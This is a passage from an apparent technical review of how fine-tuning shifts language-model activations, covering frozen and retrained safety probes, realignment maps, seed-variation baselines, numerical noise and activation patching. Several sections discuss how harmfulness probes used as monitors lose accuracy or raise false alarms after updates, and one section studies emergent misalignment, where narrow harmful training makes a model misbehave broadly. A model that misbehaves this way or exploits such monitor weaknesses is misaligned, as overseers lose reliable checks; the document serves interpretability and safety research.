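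The amount of fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference. Distillation on 800,000 long samples is a much larger intervention than a rank-16 LoRA fine-tune, yet it degraded the probes' performance less. What the fine-tuning teaches and where the probe reads may matter more.

Duan formatted each prompt as a chat and read its final token, where the model begins its answer. Fine-tuning directly trains the model's prediction at that point. Tsatsos gave the models raw text without chat formatting and averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt. Activations closer to the answer may move more, and a check by Duan is consistent with this. Across 12 comparisons, probes that read the response lost 0.082, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. Neither study tested the idea directly by trying both prompt readings on the same models.

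Layer choice seems less important. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the best layer for each test using the base model's training prompts. But when Tsatsos applied a simpler difference-of-means classifier at every layer, the largest loss was only 0.030.

Tsatsos's XSTest results look steadier than they are because each figure is a mean over eight groups of held-out prompts. With one fixed layer, the distilled Llama model's scores fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy, and both would count as large drops in Duan's study. Each group has only 50 to 75 prompts, so the individual results are noisy, but a user who cares about one topic should still test it separately.

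A classifier given only the prompt's text had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, far below the surviving probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, however, its AUC was 0.640, close to the weakest probe's 0.669. The probes' transfer therefore partly reflects sensitivity to alarming wording, so it is weaker evidence that the successor still represents harm in the same way.

### A stable AUC with a moving cut-off

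The common shift in the toy table left the frozen probe's AUC at 1 but made its old cut-off useless. Tsatsos's experiment had a similar result. At the default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models, although no AUC fell by more than 0.015. Someone who checked only AUC would miss this large increase in false alarms, which matters if the probe is used as a filter.

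Changing the prompts can shift a probe's scores as much as changing the model. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same cut-off caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, with no change to the model. A cut-off therefore needs to be reset for a new model, using prompts like those the model will receive.

AUC can also hide losses at the strict cut-offs that busy services need. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but the share of positives they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The 11.7-point estimate is noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

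### Realigning the activations

If fine-tuning has mostly rotated or stretched the activations, a correction can undo the change before the frozen probe is applied. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the base and updated models, fitted a map *A* from the updated activations to the base ones, and applied the probe to *A* times the updated activation. In the toy rotation, *A* would be a quarter turn back, and the frozen probe would again separate the inputs perfectly.

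Of the 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This rule was fairly generous, so the final AUCs are stronger evidence. The realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

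Realignment needs no labels, but it does require running the same prompts through both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The map is trained to reproduce the base model's activations, so a good probe score after realignment shows that the old distinction can be recovered from the new activations, but the fine-tuned model may no longer use it.

To reduce the number of labelled checks after an update, Duan trained a model to predict which probes would lose accuracy, using only information available before the update. On types of update it had never seen, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. The gap narrowed to 0.67 versus 0.64 for a new language model, so the predictions are more useful for deciding what to check first than for skipping checks.

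### What a retrained probe can't detect

In 42 of Duan's comparisons, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had usually moved the signal without erasing it.

Earlier work on fine-tuning usually retrained the probes. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The researchers expected its accuracy to improve after the models were fine-tuned on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. The other task in the table, SST-2, involves judging the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows average changes in probe accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

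| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average of tokens | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

After fine-tuning on CoLA, probes on the first token were more accurate on word order, but averaging all the tokens removed most of the gain. The first-token probes also did not beat an averaged probe on the original model by a significant margin. These models classify from the first token, so fine-tuning probably gathered information there that was already present in other tokens. Mosbach and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting a change in probe accuracy as knowledge gained or lost.

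The opposite mistake is to read equal accuracy as no change. Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation *x* into *Mx* + *t*, where *M* is an invertible matrix and *t* is a common shift. A map of this kind is called affine, and it includes every shift, stretch and rotation in the toy table. A probe with weights *w* and offset *b* can give every input its old score by changing to

new weights = (*M*ᵀ)⁻¹*w*

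new offset = *b* − (new weights)·*t*

A probe retrained after fine-tuning can adjust its weights, so its accuracy need not change. But most training methods penalise large weights, so a direction that fine-tuning has severely shrunk may still become harder to read. A frozen probe can't adjust, and *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) states as a proposition that such a probe can fail when the readout direction moves, even if the geometry is otherwise the same.

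Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect affine differences between models. They prove that if two models always produce the same output scores, their final-layer activations are related by an affine map, provided that the activations and output weights use every dimension. The theorem doesn't cover middle layers, which most probes read. Fine-tuning also usually changes the outputs, but they prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree, which applies better to a light fine-tune than to distillation.

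Their framework also shows that a few probes cover only a small part of a layer. A linear probe's score doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to the probe's weights. In a layer of 4,096 units, fine-tuning could therefore move activations in 4,095 dimensions without changing one probe's score, and in at least 4,092 without changing the scores of any of four probes.

Lee and Kondor prove that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only natural extensions of linear probes that have a limited number of weights and stay stable under affine maps. In the toy rearrangement, both classes have the same mean, so by the equal-means theorem a fitted linear probe learns nothing. A degree-2 probe can separate the classes with the score (unit 1 − 3) × (unit 2 − 2), which is 2 for both harmless inputs and −2 for both harmful ones. If a retrained linear probe fails, researchers should therefore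 try a quadratic one before concluding that the information is gone.

### Testing probes with noise

Probe accuracy measures the share of inputs on the correct side of the decision boundary, but not their distance from it. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures that distance indirectly. The method trains a probe on clean activations, adds Gaussian noise to the test activations, and records the critical noise, which is the lowest noise level at which accuracy falls below 60%. A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile.

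Researchers fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B with LoRA on three kinds of text. They then used linear probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman".

| Fine-tuning text | Best accuracy across layers | Fragile layers | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 6 of 16 | 7.38 |
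| Simple moral statements | 0.750 | 10 of 16 | 5.63 |
| Darwin's writings | 0.750 | 7 of 16 | 6.94 |

The three models have almost the same accuracy, but the one trained on moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong", tolerates less noise. These figures exaggerate the difference in noise tolerance for two reasons. The test used only five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10), which are too far apart to measure the critical noise well. The same levels would give a critical noise of 10 for both the original toy table and the cancelling shifts, whose exact values are 7.9 and 5.6. The model trained on moral statements also had activations about 10% smaller than the others, so the same noise disturbed them more.

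A later analysis in the same paper calculated the critical noise exactly and divided it by the typical size of the activations. This ratio was 1.37 for the model trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the models trained on the other two texts. The estimated difference between the moral and fairy-tale models was 0.44, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91. Reblitz-Richardson recommends citing these corrected figures. They still favour the original conclusion, but the interval barely excludes zero and each text had only one training run. The result is better evidence that equal probe accuracy can hide a difference between models than that training on moral statements makes representations fragile.

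Scale matters even more when comparing layers. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activation size grows about eightfold from the early to the late layers, so the same amount of noise is proportionally much smaller near the output. At one stage of pretraining, the late layers seemed to tolerate 14.7 times as much noise as the early ones. After correcting for scale, the ratio stayed between about 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training. The correction also removed an apparent decline during training. Between 4,000 and 36,000 steps, the raw critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while probe accuracy stayed near 0.95, but the corrected value rose only from 13.8 to 15.0.

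The correction can introduce an error if the typical size includes the average activation. The common shift in the toy table leaves every distance between inputs unchanged but raises the root-mean-square activation from 3 to 4.7. Dividing by this larger value lowers the critical noise from 2.6 to 1.7, which makes the probe look more fragile. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic often produces a common shift, so it is safer to subtract each model's average activation before measuring the size.

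### Probes built from a few activations

Leask and Al Moubayed propose a probe that can be updated when the representation changes. They express a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 of the model's own activations, with little loss of accuracy. Each activation comes from a particular input, so the direction can be rebuilt by running the same inputs through the fine-tuned model and summing the new activations with the same coefficients.

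In the toy table, the recipe could be "C minus A", which gives (4, 0) in the base model. After the rotation, C is at (−1, 5) and A is at (−1, 1), so the same recipe gives (0, 4), the correct new direction. A shift applied to every point cancels in the subtraction. An uneven stretch is harder to handle, because multiplying the new activations by the rebuilt direction can change the order of the scores. The scoring rule therefore also has to account for the stretch. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine transformation.

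The recipe fails after the rearrangement. A and C have not moved, so the recipe still gives (4, 0), which now scores the harmless input B as high as the harmful input C. If an ordinary frozen probe fails but the recipe works, an affine change is therefore a likely cause. If both fail, fine-tuning may have rearranged the inputs or removed the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs.

In some of their tests, Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations partly explained why probes transferred poorly from base to fine-tuned models, and that the structure of the representation had changed less than other methods indicated. Duan's realignment results suggest the same.

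## Telling a change from run-to-run variation

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds produces different activations, because the seed determines the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. Comparing a base model with a single fine-tuned model therefore can't separate the changes the training method produces every time from those specific to that run.

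A change can be compared with the distance between two runs of the same training recipe. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance for SFT, DPO and GRPO. For SFT, the distance between two runs that differed only in their seed was more than half the distance between the base model and a fine-tuned one.

### Building the rerun band

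Their main measure is a graph of sparse autoencoder features that are active together. They ran 500 passages of general text through Qwen3-1.7B and recorded the last token's activation at layers 14 and 22. SAEs trained on the base model turned each activation into at most 50 active features. Each edge of the graph links a feature *i* at layer 14 to a feature *j* at layer 22:

edge weight = average over passages of (coefficient of *i* × coefficient of *j*)

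If the coefficients for one passage are 3 and 2, that passage contributes 6 to the average. Only the 2,000 largest products count for each passage, and the graph keeps the 10,000 edges with the largest weights.

The researchers compare two graphs by their edge-Jaccard distance, which is the number of edges that appear in only one graph divided by the number that appear in at least one. If *x* of the 10,000 edges are replaced, the distance is 2*x*/(10,000 + *x*), so a distance of 0.06 means that about 309 edges have been replaced.

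Four reruns of a recipe give six pairwise distances, called seed pairs. The range of these distances is the rerun band. A contrast is the distance from the base model to a run, and it is outside the band if it is larger than every seed pair.

All the Qwen runs trained the model to call software functions. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, and the GRPO runs changed all the weights.

| Model and training | Seed pairs | Contrasts | Contrasts outside the band |
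|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

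The fifth SFT contrast in Qwen comes from an earlier run that the researchers did not use to build the band. SFT replaced about 290 to 320 edges in Qwen, while two SFT runs differed in about 175 to 195 edges. The Llama result matters because Chen and colleagues fixed the test before they had any Llama data, and because the Llama experiment used a different family of SAEs. The smallest Llama contrast was 1.7 times the largest difference between a pair of seeds.

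DPO's contrasts lie at the edge of its band regardless of the number of steps, so a small difference can change whether a run counts as inside or outside. GRPO's contrasts are no larger than the distances between GRPO runs. The model did learn its task from GRPO, with accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rising by about 36 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 50). But the graph comes from general text, where the effects of that training may be weaker.

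### Why a change inside the band may still be real

A simple model shows how much a rerun band can miss. Suppose every run adds the same change *m* to the base model's activations, plus independent noise with an average squared length of *s*². Then

average squared distance from base to run = |*m*|² + *s*²

average squared distance between two runs = 2*s*²

If the runs shared no change at all, they would be about 1.41 times as far from each other as from the base. If the two distances are equal, |*m*|² equals *s*², so half of the average squared change is common to every run. The runs can therefore share a substantial change even when they are no farther from the base than from each other.

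DPO and GRPO are close to this case. The calculation cannot estimate their shared change, because edge-Jaccard distance is not a squared length, but it supports Chen and colleagues' decision to call these results non-detections. A more sensitive test would average the signed activation changes for each input across runs, which would cancel most of the independent noise.

### The limit on certainty

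The SFT run that the researchers first examined is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average seed pair. This figure can't be converted to a p-value in the usual way because the six seed pairs come from only four runs and are not independent.

Chen and colleagues derive a limit that does apply. If fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, the base model behaves like one more run, so *k* reruns give *k* + 1 interchangeable networks. A network is the odd one out if its distance to every other network is larger than any distance among the others.

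Two networks cannot both be the odd one out. If A and C both were, take any third network G. A's status would make the distance from A to G larger than the distance from C to G, and C's status would make it smaller. So at most one of the *k* + 1 networks can be the odd one out, and each has the same chance, which gives

p ≤ 1/(*k* + 1)

Four reruns can therefore guarantee only p ≤ 1/5, however large the contrasts are relative to the seed pairs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, with every contrast outside the band of seed-pair values. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. All 20 contrasts (0.057 to 0.064) were outside the band of 190 seed pairs (0.030 to 0.039), which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048.

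The assumption behind the 1/5 limit is not strictly true, because every run starts from the base model. In the simple model above, a base model that lies in the middle of its runs should rarely be the odd one out, so 1/5 may be too cautious. Chen and colleagues do not claim this for their own measure. The size of the effect and its replication in Llama are still evidence, though neither lowers the guaranteed p-value.

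Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, each of the four SFT contrasts was larger than any of the four DPO contrasts. If the recipes had the same effect, all 70 ways of dividing the eight runs into two groups of four would be equally likely, and only two would put the four largest contrasts in one group, a probability of 1/35. The SFT runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times as high, so the result distinguishes the two recipes but doesn't show that the training objective caused the difference.

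Public models usually offer too few runs for either test. Tülu 3, a set of models built from Llama-3.1-8B, has one checkpoint each for SFT and DPO and two for reinforcement learning. SFT moved the graph by 0.331 and DPO by another 0.204, while the two reinforcement learning models were 0.097 apart. With only two runs, the lowest p-value that could be guaranteed is 1/3. These two runs also used different algorithms, so the distance between them is only a rough reference for run-to-run variation.

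### The same test with other measures

A rerun band can be built for any distance measure. Chen and colleagues compared several measures on the same Qwen runs, this time with 20 LoRA runs for SFT and four that trained all the weights. The table shows how many contrasts were outside their own band.

| Measure | SFT, LoRA | SFT, all weights | DPO, 29 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Jaccard distance | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
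| Distance between average SAE coefficients | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Distance between activations, input by input | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 1 minus linear CKA | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

An average is enough to detect SFT here, which fits the findings of Minder and colleagues, because the SFT data consisted of 900 examples of one narrow task. For DPO, three of the four runs fall outside the band when measured by the average, and none do when measured by CKA. A small shift common to all inputs would produce this pattern, since CKA ignores such shifts, but four runs so near the edge of the band are weak evidence for it.

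SFT also stood out when the researchers replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones. It was 16.4 standard deviations from the GRPO runs' mean with random directions and 15.9 with the trained SAE. They tried only one random set, but the result shows that detecting the change did not require meaningful features, although naming the features involved still does.

### A reinforcement learning signature in the base model

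Reruns cannot make up for failing to measure the base model. In the graph of one GRPO model, the top 1% of active layer 22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight. Chen and colleagues estimated the share expected by chance at about 33% by shuffling the base graph's weights among its edges. Someone who examined only the GRPO model could conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates processing in a few features, without knowing whether the base model was already as concentrated.

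But the share was already 42.7% in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Under the matched-base control, only the change in a statistic from the base model, measured with the same SAE and the same text, counts as an effect of training. The base graph does differ from the shuffled graphs by 20 standard deviations, but that difference was present in Qwen3-1.7B before any fine-tuning.

The researchers caught a similar error in their own early draft, where concentration seemed to rise from 51.1% to 84.0% with model size. The first figure came from a different, much smaller model, and the second was based on the top 1% of the whole dictionary instead of the top 1% of active features. When measured with a statistic that doesn't depend on dictionary width, concentration was almost the same at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

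### Why a changed graph is not a changed mechanism

Of the edges that the base model and all the GRPO runs kept but the examined SFT run dropped, those leading to one feature carried 63% of the weight. This feature responds mostly to numbers, spaces and formatting. This could suggest that SFT cut the connections into it.

An intervention did not support that inference. When the researchers removed the contributions of the layer 14 features involved, the formatting feature's activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The causal link was therefore no weaker after SFT, although the features were active together less strongly. The layer 14 features were also suppressing the formatting feature, which is the opposite of what the edges suggest.

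A larger test used 4,816 new passages. The researchers took the layer 14 features that appeared only in the SFT graph and replaced their contributions with those from another passage. They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They repeated this with features found only in the base graph and with random features that fired about as often.

Replacing the SFT-only features affects the output of both the SFT model and the base model. With graphs of 10,000 edges, it changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much as replacing random features when comparing means, and 3.5 times as much when comparing medians. With graphs of 5,000 edges, it produced a KL divergence of 0.549 in the SFT model and 0.581 in the base model.

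If SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, they should matter more after training than before. The researchers tested this with

interaction = (effect of SFT-only − effect of base-only features, in the SFT model) − (the same difference in the base model)

A positive value would have supported a new mechanism, but the result was −0.027 with 5,000 edges and −0.016 with 10,000, and both 95% intervals were entirely below zero. With 2,000 edges, the base-only features had less effect than random ones, so the comparison failed a check the researchers had set in advance. They therefore claim a reproducible change in which features are active together, but not a change in mechanism.

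### Numerical noise

Chen and colleagues first reported that DPO appeared to have a larger effect with longer training. The number of contrasts outside the band rose from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60. But they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others. Rebuilding the base graph on a newer type moved it by 0.037, about as much as changing the seed. When all the graphs were built on one type of GPU, the counts became three, one and three, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

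These differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order often depends on the type of GPU and on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. A graph that keeps exactly 10,000 edges magnifies such differences, because a tiny change in an edge's weight can add it to the graph or remove it.

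*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect of batch size on unmodified models. The table gives the median distance between two activations for the same prompt, as a fraction of the activation's length. fp16 and bf16 both use 16 bits per number, but fp16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding steps are eight times finer.

| Model | bf16 | fp16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
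| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.0013 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.005 | Unusable (values too large for the format) |

The largest activation change that Chopra found, about 0.28 on this scale, is far above this noise. Changes from light reinforcement learning are harder to distinguish from it. The models that Tsatsos excluded for barely changing, with cosines of at least 0.9998, had moved by at most about 0.02. In bf16, changing only the batch size could produce a change half that large.

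Run-to-run variation affects nearest-neighbour measures such as Jaccard similarity more than it affects CKA, so they have a greater need for a numerical baseline. In Khatri's tests on prompts, CKA stayed at or above 0.995, but in bf16 the lists of ten nearest neighbours lost about 5% of their overlap.

Run-to-run variation hardly affected the probes when the text was the same. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When the model generated text with bf16, changing the batch size led it to write a different token by the 20th token in 25% of cases. Probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where the tokens matched. If a base and a fine-tuned model each write their own answers, rounding alone can make the probes' inputs differ.

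### Variation from pre-training

Seeds have a larger effect when training starts from scratch. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended a family of small language models to ten pre-training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their initial weights and in how the training data was shuffled and packed.

Models with different seeds usually had similar average accuracy but gave different answers to many questions. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

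Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower final accuracy. A random choice of four of those ten runs would miss both outliers one time in three. The range of variation across the four runs would then look narrow, and an ordinary but unlucky run could be mistaken for the effect of a new training method.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic probes followed similar paths across seeds, but the directions of probes trained on successive checkpoints of the same run still differed by about 20° near the end of pre-training. Tsatsos found rotations of 17° to 35° after fine-tuning. The two angles measure different things in different models, so they can't be compared directly, but they show why a rotation needs a baseline measured in the same way on the same model.

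The run-to-run variation in PolyPythias is the right reference for comparing separately pre-trained networks. It would be too wide for judging a fine-tune, because reruns of a fine-tuning recipe start from the same base model.

### An internal transition that did not recur

In emergent misalignment, narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave broadly. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition to this behavior, marked internally by an abrupt turn in the LoRA weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by alternating its training between risky and safe financial advice.

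To find turns, they took the LoRA weights *v* at one step, five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed

cosine between (*v* earlier − *v* now) and (*v* later − *v* now)

The cosine is −1 if training moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 in the first phase of risky training, but not in the later phases. The spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and the cosine rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

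This measure has a noise floor too. If the weights only jitter at random around a fixed point, the expected cosine is about +0.5, because both differences contain the same random error in the current *v*. A rise from −1 towards 0.5 may therefore simply mean that training has slowed enough for noise to dominate. Rao and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out very small movements.

Their results weaken but don't refute the claim of a general internal transition. The spike came from a run with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, while the misalignment rates they compare it with came from a larger, rank-32 setup. They report no reruns with other seeds, so it is unclear how often such a spike appears by chance. They tracked weights rather than activations, so it is also unclear whether the activations changed abruptly.

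Their behavioural results contained a separate artefact, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model almost at once, and further training on risky answers no longer misaligned it. After the researchers matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned again.

### A procedure for comparing models

The following steps would separate most real changes from the kinds of noise described above.

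1. Rerun the fine-tuning with new seeds, and let everything vary that would vary in a fresh run. Chen and colleagues' first DPO runs all saw the examples in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the order for each run, the standard deviation of the seed pairs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and none of the four contrasts was outside the band.
2. Compare the unchanged base model with itself at another batch size. Any distance is numerical noise, and a fine-tuned model has to exceed it. Any statistic reported for the fine-tuned model also needs a value for the base.
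3. Give every model the same tokens. If the question concerns text that the models write themselves, save one set of answers and run all the models on it.
4. Use one type of GPU, one number format and one batch size for all the models, and record the software versions. Fixing the seed is not enough. When Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice with the same seed, code and hardware, the runs matched for five steps and then diverged.
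5. Include a change that the test ought to detect. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on function-calling prompts, where GRPO's effect should have been easier to find. But the GRPO runs now varied about 25 times as much as on general text, and even SFT no longer stood out from them. The test had failed its positive control, so its failure to detect GRPO was not evidence that GRPO had changed little.

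## Whether a detected change matters for behaviour

A difference that exceeds the rerun band shows that fine-tuning changed the activations, but the network's outputs may be exactly the same as before. A measure is sensitive to a change if its value moves, and the change is relevant if the network's output depends on the part of the activations that changed.

Adding an output to the toy table shows that CKA and behaviour can change independently. Suppose the later layers make the network refuse any request whose value on unit 1 is above 3, so it refuses C and D. Multiplying unit 2 by 10 lowers CKA to 0.28, but the network still refuses only C and D. The quarter turn leaves CKA at 1, but no request then has a value above 3 on unit 1, so the network refuses none of them.

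The second result assumes that the later layers stayed the same. If fine-tuning also changed their rule to "unit 2 above 3", the network would refuse C and D again. A measure based on one layer doesn't include the weights above it, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests relevance by intervening. Researchers run one model, the donor, on a prompt and save its activations at some layer. They then run the other model, the recipient, on the same prompt, overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones, and let it finish. If the recipient's answers move towards the donor's, the overwritten activations carried at least part of the difference:

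share transferred = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

If the base model scores 40%, the fine-tuned model 80% and the patched base model 70%, the patch transferred 75% of the difference.

A patch can cover a whole layer, the tokens of one part of the prompt, or a few directions. To patch only the directions in the columns of a matrix U (perpendicular vectors of length 1), researchers compute

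patched activation = recipient's activation + UUᵀ(donor's activation − recipient's activation)

Minder and colleagues' edit, which restored the base model's value along the average difference, was a patch of this kind with one direction.

Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether a change is enough to produce the new behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that change. The two tests can give different answers when fine-tuning makes more than one change. If either of two changes is enough alone, adding one produces the behaviour, but removing one has no effect. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one eliminates it, but adding only one doesn't produce it.

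### Large changes in layers that matter less

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also causally important to the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and English–French translation. They measured change by comparing the attention patterns and activations of the base and fine-tuned models layer by layer.

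The researchers estimated causal importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. They hid the informative words in each input, such as "tedious" in a film review, and estimated how much worse the answer would be if one edge carried its signal from the input with those words hidden. The estimate multiplies the change in the signal by the answer's sensitivity to it, so they did not have to run the model separately for every edge.

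Real patches to the 400 highest-scoring edges for each model and task lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges. The ranking therefore identifies important edges, although overwriting 400 random edges also does a lot of damage.

Causal importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention were. On a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly), importance scored 0.40 to 0.74, and attention change scored higher in every comparison. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. CKA fell furthest in roughly the last tenth of the network, to about 0.7 to 0.9. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak but give no correlation coefficient.

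The study's patches came from the fine-tuned model run on damaged inputs, not from the base model. A component that already carried out the task before fine-tuning, and hardly changed, would therefore still score as important. The results are good evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to where a task is carried out, but they don't measure how much each layer's change contributed to the new behaviour.

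In a more direct test, the researchers froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine cases, the model performed 2 to 84% better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Changes to the shared components therefore probably caused some of the forgetting. But freezing any large group of weights might have helped, and the researchers do not report a comparison with freezing an equal number of random components.

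A large drop in similarity is a reason to test behaviour, but it can't replace the test. Davari and colleagues' classifier kept working as CKA fell towards zero, and refusal rates in Malhotra and colleagues' base models stayed flat as the models' geometry changed.

### Information that stays while its use changes

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, patched activations between base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The score is *d′*, which is the separation *d* in the earlier formula AUC = Φ(*d*/√2). A score of 0 is guessing, and a negative score means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

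Probes separated the two kinds of text in all six model families, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near zero or below. Post-training lowered these scores by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

Frozen probes transferred well at the tokens of the text, where they lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were already at the maximum score, which can hide a loss, but no model lost more than 0.16 on the short chats, where a loss would have shown. This contrast is consistent with Duan's losses, measured at the final token of a chat prompt, being larger than Tsatsos's.

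In a second task, on public data, the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Here SFT improved the answers. The next table gives *d′* for two model families when Laubrock patched SFT activations into the base model at layer 16 of 32.

| Task and model | Base | SFT | Base, patched at the text | Base, patched after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
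| Authorship of summaries, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Authorship of summaries, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.17 to −0.05 (all layers tested) | −0.61 |
| Negated statements, Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | No effect | 4.15 |
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 1.51 | 3.26 |

The positions after the text hold the question or the instruction to answer. At this depth, they accounted for the whole difference in every row, whether SFT had improved or worsened the answers. The text itself accounted for none of it in three rows and about a third in the last.

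A retrained probe may also reveal little about a change. For the negated statements, probes on the base models already separated true from false perfectly, so retraining them after SFT could not show any improvement, even though Apertus went from ranking the statements backwards to ranking them perfectly.

For text tokens in the middle of these networks, it is fair to say that the information stays and only its use changes, but this does not hold at every layer and position. Patching in the SFT activations for the statement alone at layer 12 transferred 82% of OLMo 2's improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how that model represents a negated statement, as well as how it uses the result. At the last token, even retrained probes detected authorship less well after post-training in four of the six families, with drops of up to 0.90.

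A small amount of training data changed how the model used the information that probes detect. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled news texts. Adding the labelled texts raised *d′* on new news texts from −0.30 to 4.28, with little change in the probe results at the text tokens. It also lowered *d′* on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way.

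### The expected geometry and the useful directions

Even when a change has the shape that theory predicts, it may not account for the improvement that came with it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers on circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share one point. Each circle lies in a plane that a pair of linear probes can read.

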